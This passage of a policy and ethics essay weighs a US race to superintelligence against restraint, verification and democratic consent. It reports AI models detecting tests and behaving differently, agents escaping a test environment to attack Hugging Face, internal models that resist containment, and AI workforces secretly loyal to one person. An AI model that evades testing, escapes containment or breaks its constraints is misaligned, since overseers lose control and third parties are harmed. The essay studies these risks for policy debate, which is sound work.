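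To escape that threat, the country would need either a first strike that destroyed every enemy weapon or a nearly perfect defence. A first strike would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and bombers all at once, in an operation with thousands of steps that nobody could rehearse. If an attacker had an independent 99 percent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons, it would have only a 37 percent chance of destroying them all. The defender can also add decoys and disconnect its command systems from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not be enough, because an enemy could smuggle bombs in or send them by underwater drone.

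If Fearon is right, neither a race nor a preventive attack on a rival's project has much military purpose. His argument therefore weakens Aschenbrenner's case and gives less reason to fear one of the three dangers that Katzke and Futerman describe. The other two dangers remain, since an AI that could not disarm a nuclear power might still escape human control or help someone seize power at home.

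Rendall and colleagues suggest that people guessing whether superintelligence could defeat a nuclear deterrent may be like gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon concedes one such possibility, that an AI could brainwash or blackmail a country's leaders, and has no answer to it. But he points out that if superintelligence could do anything, nobody could trust their own government with it, so racing for it would still make little sense. Fearon's argument is stronger for any AI that people can describe in some detail.

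But governments may not believe it. Karl Mueller, another contributor to the collection, stresses that leaders act on what they think a technology can do. A false belief that a rival was about to neutralise a country's deterrent could cause a war as easily as a true one.

### Would speed make the race safer?

The political scientist Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the long wait before AGI, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got. Between 1945 and 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union were deeply uncertain about each other and went through repeated crises in Berlin, Korea and Cuba. A shorter wait would leave less time for states to misjudge each other. Once AGI arrived, governments could use it to forecast how a rival would react to a blockade or sanctions, and so avoid such mistakes.

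This argument depends more on openness than on speed. Kreps assumes governments can see roughly how well their rivals' models perform and how much computing power they use. A state race would probably reduce that openness, because Aschenbrenner's proposed project would move its researchers to a secure site and treat their methods as military secrets.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found, to their surprise, that the danger rises as teams learn more about each other's capabilities. A team that knows exactly how far behind it is knows how many precautions it must drop to win, whereas a team that is unsure may keep some of them. Letting each side see the other's safety measures would help more, because it would reassure a rival without showing it how to overtake.

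Kreps also assumed that AGI was 15 to 30 years away, so going faster might have removed a decade of uncertainty. But Brundage predicted in the same collection that by the end of 2027 computers would do almost every valuable computer-based task better and more cheaply than people. If that is nearly right, speeding up would shorten the wait only slightly and leave less time for safety research when it was most needed.

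### Is China racing?

The case for an American race to superintelligence depends on China racing too, and the evidence that it is doing so is weak. Rendall and colleagues see neither the secrecy nor the tight control of technology that marked the nuclear arms race. They quote Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI policy at Cambridge, as concluding that people associated with the United States have created almost all of the story of a race. At least in public, China does not obviously talk or act as if it wants to reach superintelligence first. Graham Allison also failed to find a secret Chinese project.

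The American government has not always acted as though it were in a race. It has repeatedly loosened its export controls and allowed Nvidia to sell powerful H200 chips to China under certain conditions, which would be strange if a few months' lead could decide the future of the world.

The United States hid the Manhattan Project from most of Congress in the 1940s, so a lack of evidence does not rule out a secret Chinese programme. But such a programme would be harder to run now, because it would need data centres that satellites can see and chips that China has trouble buying. The more serious worry is that a large American project with the stated aim of military superiority would give China a strong reason to start its own later. China could then win, which Rendall and colleagues count as the simplest of the race's dangers.

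### Speed and control in late 2026

Since these arguments appeared, better evidence has come out on how fast AI is improving and how well its makers control it. Much of that evidence concerns Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

In February 2026 Anthropic published a report on the risk from AI that automates AI research. METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, reviewed the report that May and judged that it did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how people used its models, and METR thought the survey's small sample and question wording made it poor evidence of the overall risk.

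METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* then used internal data to estimate that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Most of the increase probably came from AI helping with the research. A few days later, Anthropic stated in an amended securities filing that it had met its own safety threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on what it expected from future models and its overall pace.

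This is good evidence that the feedback Aschenbrenner described has begun. But it is still far short of ten years' progress in one, and well-specified tasks are the easiest kind to speed up. The findings are also hard for outsiders to check, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Rendall and colleagues had warned that a state race would make it harder for the public to judge the risks, and here commercial competition alone had that effect.

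The evidence on control is more worrying. In November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that both companies had models far more powerful than their public ones. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed the strongest could be released safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted training to stop. OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back.

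Employees who fear the technology have seen the models, which few of the outside experts in this debate have, though they could still be overestimating or underestimating the risk. Rendall and colleagues also cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI's AI agents and the company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems already knowingly break rules meant to constrain them. Leading models can often detect when they are being tested and sometimes behave differently as a result, so a good test result is less reassuring than it would be for a rocket engine.

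Employees at both companies are debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. Keeping a model internal would not make it safe, as Anthropic pointed out. The model could still help build its successor, and only a few hundred or a few thousand people would have access to the most capable AI in the world. Secret models would also leave foreign governments guessing about the size of the American lead, which is the uncertainty that Kreps fears.

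The late-2026 evidence suggests that superintelligence is nearer than it seemed, which strengthens the case for government involvement. It also suggests that control will be harder, and this counts against a race because a country gains little from an extra year's lead if it cannot control what it builds.

### One project or several

Merging the American laboratories would end the competition between them, and in the race model, having fewer teams usually reduces the danger. A merger would also let the government impose one security standard and gather the computing power that Berg and Ho describe.

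A single project has no competitor to expose its mistakes, and its staff cannot easily leave to work somewhere safer. Concentrating the work in one place also makes it easier to sabotage or attack. Above all, a single project gives one small group control of the most powerful AI. *AI-Enabled Coups*, a 2025 report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes how the head of a project or of a state might build an AI workforce secretly loyal to one person. If there were several laboratories, they could inspect each other's models for such hidden loyalties.

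A government could get much of the benefit of merging the companies by instead imposing the same safety, testing and security rules on all of them. If every company had to wait for the same test, none would fall behind the others by waiting. This would do less than a merger to increase the lead over China, but it would also look less like preparation for war.

### An open programme like Apollo

A government could instead run a large civilian programme openly, as NASA did, and invite other countries to take part. If the programme aimed to build the most powerful AI possible, openness would give rivals and terrorists access to the results. An open programme makes more sense if it aims to keep AI under control.

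Every country would gain from research on controlling AI, because no state wants its rival to lose control of a superintelligence. During the Cold War the United States told the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that prevent the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Rendall and colleagues propose sharing methods for controlling AI in the same way, and think this might succeed even if arms control failed. Charles Jones's estimate of what the research might be worth is well above the cost of a programme on Apollo's scale.

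A programme to learn how to control superintelligence would be harder to manage than Apollo. Nobody can test control of a superintelligence before one exists, so the programme would have no clear marker of success like the Moon landing. Some safety research also makes AI more useful, which speeds up its development. Developers would not have to use the safety methods the programme produced, so it could make a race less deadly without ending it.

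### Deterring each other's projects

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence for AI called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction. Each great power would threaten to sabotage any project that came close to superintelligence, so none would try to build it.

Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explain why deterring rival AI projects with threats of sabotage might not be stable. Each project's security would have to be strong enough to keep terrorists from stealing the models, but weak enough for rival governments to see inside and interfere. States would also have to know when to act. Under nuclear deterrence they would respond to an attack that everybody can see, but here they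 would have to act in advance, when experts may not agree that there is a danger. Doubts about whether states would really strike data centres reassure anyone who fears a war, but they also weaken the plan, because a threat does not deter if nobody expects a government to carry it out.

### Verified restraint

Barnett and Scher prefer an "off switch", by which they mean the laws, institutions and technical tools that would let countries halt dangerous AI development together. Here is how they rate it against the other paths they consider:

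| Path | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Harmful lock-in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off switch, then an international halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US national project | High | Low | High | High |
| Companies with little regulation | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| Mutual threats of sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

Lock-in means that harmful conditions, such as a worldwide dictatorship, become permanent. The ratings are their own judgements, and they believe that superintelligence built soon would probably lead to human extinction. Someone less worried about that would give more weight to the downsides of a halt, including delayed medicines and perhaps decades of further research before development could resume. But the national project does badly in their table even if the column for loss of control is ignored.

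Whether a halt could work depends largely on inspection. Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman argue that arms control is rare because inspections thorough enough to confirm that a country is complying may also reveal enough to threaten its security. Vaynman and Tristan Volpe later added that a treaty is most likely to succeed when inspectors can easily tell a technology's military version from its civilian one, and when the technology is not spread throughout the economy.

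Katzke and Futerman apply this test to superintelligence and are optimistic. They expect a superintelligence project to be separate from ordinary AI and to need the largest data centres, which are visible to satellites. Vaynman and Volpe themselves are more pessimistic in their chapter for Kreps and colleagues. They place AI in a "dead zone" for arms control because its civilian and military uses are so similar and intermixed. They suggest that leading states and companies form a cartel and agree on ways to mark military AI so others can recognise it.

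Events in 2026 support the pessimists on this point. The most advanced models come from companies that also sell AI to the public, and the same data centres can train a new model or serve customers. A project to build superintelligence may therefore look like a profitable business from outside. Inspectors would need to know where the chips were and what they were being used for.

Brundage thinks countries could verify limits on the most advanced AI systems, though not on every small one. A chip can perform only so many calculations a second, and few companies make the best chips, so inspectors could work out how a country had used most of its computing power and question it about the rest. Special hardware could confirm that a company had kept to certain limits without revealing its methods. In the long run, better algorithms will probably let people build dangerous systems with ordinary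 equipment, as Rendall and colleagues warn, so verification might provide safety for years but not permanently.

A government can develop these tools without first deciding to halt anything. They would help both a country that wanted restraint and one that feared its rival was cheating. Brundage notes that nuclear inspection took years of research and negotiation. A government that might need something similar for AI therefore has reason to start early.

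## Whether a government may take such a bet for its people

A bet can make sense for a state and still be wrong to impose on the people who would suffer if it failed. The people on Rongelap and the crew of the *Lucky Dragon* never agreed to the hydrogen bomb test that made them ill. Writers on the ethics of war ask what a state may do when its survival is at stake, and writers on risk ask when anyone may expose others to possible harm.

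### Supreme emergency

*Just and Unjust Wars* (1977), by the American philosopher Michael Walzer, gives the best-known account of what a desperate state may do. Walzer argues that armies may not attack civilians, however much it would help them win, except in a "supreme emergency". The danger must be imminent and of an unusual and horrifying kind, which rules out the loss of territory or prestige.

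Walzer's main example is Britain from the summer of 1940, when France fell, to the summer of 1942. Nazi conquest was a real possibility, and bombers were Britain's only means of striking Germany. They could not reliably hit anything smaller than a city. A 1941 study found that only a third of the aircraft that attacked their target dropped their bombs within five miles of it. Walzer concludes, with hesitation, that Britain was justified in bombing German cities in those two years, but not after the emergency ended, when most of the bombing took place.

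Walzer thinks that civilians keep their right not to be attacked even during an emergency, and that leaders who override it remain guilty of doing so. The only other limit on leaders is that they must not cause an even worse disaster.

*Supreme Emergencies Without the Bad Guys* (Sandin, 2008) sets out several objections to Walzer's doctrine. If terrible consequences can justify killing innocent people, it is hard to say why slightly less terrible ones cannot. Governments that have used the exception once may also be tempted to use it again. A further objection concerns the special weight Walzer gives to the survival of a community. Suppose a small nation could save itself only by killing far more people than it had citizens, but the deaths were spread so widely that no other nation disappeared. Walzer's doctrine seems to permit this, which is hard to accept.

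Critics also accuse Walzer of inconsistency, because he rejects similar reasoning when terrorists use it. Lund (2011), in *Reconsidering “Supreme Emergencies”*, replies that the exception for supreme emergencies is very narrow and fits Walzer's view that political communities have value of their own.

The philosopher Brian Orend treats a supreme emergency as a tragedy in which every choice is wrong. People will fight to survive anyway, so Orend gives them five practical rules: act only as a last resort, declare their intentions publicly, appeal to other countries for help, aim only at survival, and have a reasonable chance of success. Sandin objects that most of these are really moral rules, because a country facing destruction would do better, from a purely selfish point of view, to try anything with the slightest chance of working, and perhaps to keep quiet about it. Sandin concedes that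 the rules are sensible for avoiding extreme measures in the first place, and a government planning a crash programme is usually still at that stage.

### When the danger is only feared

Winston Churchill used the phrase "supreme emergency" in 1939 to argue for mining the waters of neutral Norway, through which Germany shipped iron ore. Walzer rejects the claim because British armies had not yet fought a battle, Britain had other ways to resist, and Churchill was seeking a quick advantage. Britain laid the mines on 8 April 1940, and Germany invaded Norway the next day, largely in response to months of poorly hidden British planning. The plan therefore helped bring the war to people who had tried to stay out of it.

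The fear of a German atomic bomb easily met the second condition, since a Nazi government with such a weapon would have been horrifying, but nobody knew whether the danger was imminent. The United States needed Walzer's exception only to drop a bomb on a city, not to build one as insurance, because research is not in itself an attack. By the time it dropped the bomb, Germany had surrendered, and Walzer did not consider the war with Japan a supreme emergency.

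An atomic bomb does little harm until someone decides to use it, whereas a superintelligence might escape control before anyone had decided to use it against an enemy. Building one may therefore endanger people immediately, so its builders need a justification earlier than a bomb's builders do. The requirement not to cause a worse disaster becomes very hard to meet. Sandin illustrates the problem with the fear among Manhattan Project scientists that a bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Their calculation indicated that it would not, but people in an emergency are short of time and information, which makes them worse than usual at judging whether their remedy is more dangerous than the threat.

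In *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron asks whether a country's enemies could use the doctrine too. If the United States may take extreme risks because China might build superintelligence first, China may do the same because the United States might. Each would then create the emergency that excuses the other's risk-taking. The doctrine better supports a state that has already tried to negotiate, because only that state can claim to be acting as a last resort.

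In *Just and Unjust Proliferation*, Bass (2020) applies a similar test to states that want nuclear weapons. The least bad candidate would face a radical enemy, have exhausted its other options, answer to its voters, and work to settle its conflicts so that it could disarm quickly. Bass argues that such a state has duties to the rest of humanity as well as to its citizens, and that most existing nuclear powers would fail the test.

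### Is expected benefit enough?

Most public decisions about risk rest on multiplying each possible gain or loss by its probability, adding up the results, and going ahead if the total is positive. Under this rule, a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing all 8 billion people alive would count as a loss of 8 million lives, so a programme that carried this risk would be approved if it were expected to save 20 million.

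The rule is consistent and stops governments from ignoring large benefits because they fear small dangers. But it does not account for who gains and who bears the risk. Economists sometimes answer that the winners could compensate the losers, but compensation does little for people who have died.

The Swedish philosopher Sven Ove Hansson starts instead from each person's right not to be put at risk by others. Taken strictly, that right would forbid driving, so Hansson, in *The Ethics of Risk* (2013), allows exceptions. A government may expose someone to a risk if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Traffic roughly qualifies, because most people endanger others a little and gain a great deal from travel. The test at Bikini did not qualify, because the people of the Marshall Islands, a United Nations territory under American administration,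 bore the risk of a weapon meant to protect someone else. In April 1954 their leaders petitioned the United Nations to stop the tests or at least make them safer, but the tests continued until 1958.

John Oberdiek, an American legal philosopher, argues in *Imposing Risk* (2017) that a risk can wrong people whom it never harms. Someone who secretly buries mines in a field takes safe paths away from everyone who crosses it, including those who never step on one. Such a risk reduces people's control over their own lives, so whoever imposes it owes each of them a justification, and a large total benefit to other people is not enough to provide one.

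These two views, adding up lives and looking at each person's claim separately, are closer on extinction than they first appear. Compare a programme that is certain to kill 8 million people, chosen at random from the whole world, with one that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone. Both have the same expected number of deaths and expose each person to the same risk of death, roughly what an American faces from traffic over nine years. Neither view shows why the second programme might be worse, which is that it could leave nobody to recover or to be born.

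### People abroad and people not yet born

Americans make up about 4 percent of the world's population, so if an American project carried a risk of extinction, about 96 percent of the people exposed would have no vote on it. A proper cost-benefit analysis counts foreigners equally, but government agencies usually count only effects on their own country. Hansson's condition is more demanding because it requires that foreigners get a fair share of the benefits. Leopold Aschenbrenner's proposed project would offer them such a share if they gave up their own projects, but they would have no say in whether it went ahead.

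No government could obtain the consent of 8 billion people, and requiring it would block almost everything, including measures to reduce existing dangers. A treaty among many states is more realistic. It would still leave out people whose governments do not represent them, but it would give other countries some power to refuse or bargain.

Extinction would prevent future people from ever existing, so it is hard to say that it would violate their rights. A theory based on individual claims may therefore miss most of the loss. A theory that adds up lives includes future people, but they can then outweigh nearly anything people need today, as in Nick Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste*.

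The philosopher Jeff McMahan proposed a compromise for nuclear policy, which Bass describes. A government should choose the policy most likely to avoid the worst disaster for future generations, unless that policy raises the chance of a lesser disaster by significantly more than it lowers the chance of the worst one. With made-up figures for AI, the rule works like this:

| Policy | Chance of extinction | Chance of domination by a rival |
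|---|---|---|
| Race | 6% | 10% |
| Restraint, if rivals mostly comply | 2% | 12% |
| Restraint, if rivals mostly cheat | 2% | 40% |

Restraint cuts the risk of extinction by four percentage points. If rivals mostly comply, it adds only two points to the risk of domination, so under McMahan's rule the government should choose restraint. If they mostly cheat, it adds thirty points, and the rule no longer requires restraint. The rule gives weight to future people's interests without letting them settle every decision, though "significantly more" leaves a lot to judgement. Under the rule, inspection matters morally as well as strategically, because a government that can check whether its rivals are complying has a weaker excuse for racing.

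### Who knew and who agreed

Voters cannot approve every risk one by one, so they leave most of these decisions to representatives. The programmes differed greatly in how much those representatives knew:

| Programme | The legislature | The public |
|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project | A few leaders knew from 1944, and the rest voted money without knowing its purpose | Learned of it after Hiroshima |
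| Hydrogen bomb | One committee debated it in secret | First heard of it when a senator mentioned it on television in November 1949 |
| Apollo | Voted on the budget every year | Knew the goal and the rough cost |
| French reactors | Held no vote on the 1974 plan | Knew the plan, but had little influence |

In February 1944 Henry Stimson, George Marshall and Vannevar Bush told three leaders of the House of Representatives about the atomic bomb. The three agreed to get the money approved without telling their colleagues what it was for. Harry Truman, then a senator investigating waste in war spending, had dropped his questions about the project in 1943 at Stimson's request. He received a full briefing only on 25 April 1945, thirteen days after he became president.

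Americans in 1942 would probably have approved of building the bomb if anyone had been able to ask them. But agreeing to a race against Germany is different from agreeing to bomb Japan or to begin a nuclear arms race. Truman did not seek Congress's approval before bombing Hiroshima, and nobody asked Congress about beginning an arms race.

A government can be open about such a bet and still lack public agreement. Congress funded Apollo even though most Americans objected to the price, but the cost was public, and Congress later cut it. Austria went further and held a referendum on nuclear power in November 1978, after building its first plant, at Zwentendorf. Voters rejected nuclear power by 50.5 percent to 49.5, and the finished plant never opened. Holding the vote before construction would have been cheaper, but the result shows that a democracy can abandon a project even after spending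 the money.

### Speed and secrecy

Defenders of secret programmes argue that an open debate would tell the enemy what to build and give it time to catch up. Bass describes the extreme case of a nuclear attack, in which one person or a handful must decide because there is no time to gather a legislature. He also mentions the legal scholar Adrian Vermeule's suggestion that the emergency powers executives claim against terrorists go no further than reasonable legislators would grant. On that view, secrecy only speeds up a decision that legislators would have reached anyway.

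A crash programme takes years, so it leaves time for oversight that a launch decision made in minutes may not. The Manhattan Project lasted long enough for Congress to ask whether Germany was really building a bomb, and a small committee could have asked in secret. But nobody with the power to stop the project was responsible for asking. Because of the secrecy, most of the people who might have noticed that the project's purpose had changed did not know enough to object, apart from a few scientists like Joseph Rotblat.

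Secret committees are only a partial remedy, because members may become attached to the programmes they oversee. Senator McMahon, whose committee oversaw atomic energy, was one of the hydrogen bomb's leading advocates. It also helps to separate what must stay secret from what can be discussed openly. Enemies could have used a bomb's design in 1949, but they would have gained little from a public debate on whether to propose a test ban before going ahead. Similarly, an AI laboratory has good reason to protect its model weights and training methods, but legislators do not need to see these to discuss the goal, the estimated risks and the results that would stop the work.

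### What people say about AI

Polls show that Americans are wary of AI, but each one answers only the question it asked. Here are four, from the Pew Research Center, Gallup, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, and Quinnipiac University:

| Poll | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Pew, 2025 | Does the growing use of AI in daily life make you more excited or more concerned? | 50% more concerned, 10% more excited, most others equally both |
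| Gallup, 2025 | Should the government keep rules on AI safety and data security even if AI develops more slowly? | 80% yes, while 9% preferred speed with fewer rules |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | How should developers proceed with superhuman AI? | 64% not until it is proven safe and controllable, or never; 5% fast and without regulation |
| Quinnipiac, 2026 | Do you trust AI executives, and will AI do more good than harm in your daily life? | 74% lack trust, 34% expect more good |

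The questions summarize the pollsters' wording. Basu reports the Quinnipiac figures, and Zvi Mowshowitz reports the Institute's in *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*.

The third poll's question comes closest to describing an all-in commitment, but its wording favours caution because few people would choose a dangerous technology over one that is proven safe. Gallup's question is better because it mentions a drawback of caution, slower development. None of the four questions covers whether people would accept a delay if China carried on, the choice that supporters of a race say the country faces. Support for Apollo fell when pollsters mentioned money, and support for a ban on superintelligence might fall if they mentioned China. Even so, the polls show that the government cannot claim public enthusiasm for the present course.

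In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can do it safely and controllably, and "strong public buy-in". The statement has more than 71,000 signatures. According to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter 65*, the signatories include five Nobel laureates, religious leaders and political figures from both left and right. In *Prominent scientists, faith leaders, policymakers and artists call for a prohibition*, the Institute objects that companies are pursuing the technology without "broad public consent".

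The statement reverses the usual burden of proof, since companies would have to win agreement before starting, much as Hansson's theory requires. But it does not specify who would measure the consensus, how much support would be enough, or whether the public means Americans or everyone exposed to the risk. It works well as a protest, but a law would have to settle these questions.

### The lawsuit

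On 12 November 2026 four non-profit groups asked a court in San Francisco to stop the leading AI developers from building more capable systems. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) names Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The groups also want to bar the companies from deploying such systems and from letting AI carry out or direct research into them, according to EconoTimes' *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems* (2026).

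The groups rely on a California law against unfair business practices, arguing that the companies endanger public health and interfere with other people's property, such as computer systems (Swenson, 2026, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*). Much of their evidence comes from the companies. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has put the chance of AI's future going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent. The complaint also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI accident. If so, the public is bearing that risk without having been asked.

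California's attorney general has brought a much narrower case. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* concerns the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. Hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and attacked the site for about two and a half days. OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The state dismisses talk of rogue AI and calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", because OpenAI had tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards.

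The state's case is easier for a court to handle, since the harm has already happened and a judge can order specific precautions. The non-profits are asking a judge to settle a national question under a state business law, based on harms that mostly haven't happened yet. Even so, a lawsuit that gets past its early stages can force companies to hand over internal documents, which would help legislators and voters judge the risk.

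### The bills before Congress

Congress has not yet passed a law regulating frontier AI, although Democrats stressed the need for one as they won back control in the November elections. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) compares three main proposals, all of which would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department that could block dangerous models. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes a fourth, more drastic proposal.

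| Proposal | Main sponsor | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Representative Lori Trahan | Sets no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Senator Adam Schiff | Requires approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act | A discussion draft with one Republican backer | Puts government evaluators inside companies and allows limits on how fast AI improves |
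| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar | Outlaws superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, and pauses advanced development |

Requiring approval before release would not be enough if companies kept their most powerful models for internal use, which some of their employees are now discussing. The SAFE AI Act handles this better because its evaluators would work inside the companies, but most of its measures would not start for 18 months. The Sanders and Casar bill is the only one that would have Congress decide on the goal itself, but as its critics point out, a broad list of forbidden traits could cover systems already in use. A simpler first step would be to require a vote in Congress before any company or agency trains a model above a set level of capability.

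### The cost of waiting

Delay also harms people who have not agreed to it. If superintelligence could cure most diseases, some people would die because others had chosen to wait. Bostrom makes this point by comparing the development of superintelligence to risky surgery.

But a patient accepts the operation only for himself, whereas a government would take this bet for everyone, and people's interests differ. Suppose success would add 40 years to each person's life and failure would kill everyone immediately. Among people who care only about living longer, someone who expects to live another five years would accept up to an 89 percent chance of failure, while someone with 60 years left would accept at most 40 percent. Neither is unreasonable, and a government cannot respect both choices with a single policy.

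One reason to accept some delay is that a government can reverse it. If superintelligence would have worked, waiting a year means that many people die whom it could have saved, but the next government is still free to go ahead. Extinction would leave nobody to change the decision. Some people also argue that the losses from delay count for less, because disease kills those patients and the government merely fails to save them. That argument is less convincing for a ban, because a ban would stop companies from trying to help.

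Being able to reverse a decision only helps if someone reconsiders it. A ban with no end date could last through habit long after the danger had passed, just as a crash programme can. If the ban expired every two years unless Congress renewed it, its supporters would have to defend the delay in public, including to the patients it affected.
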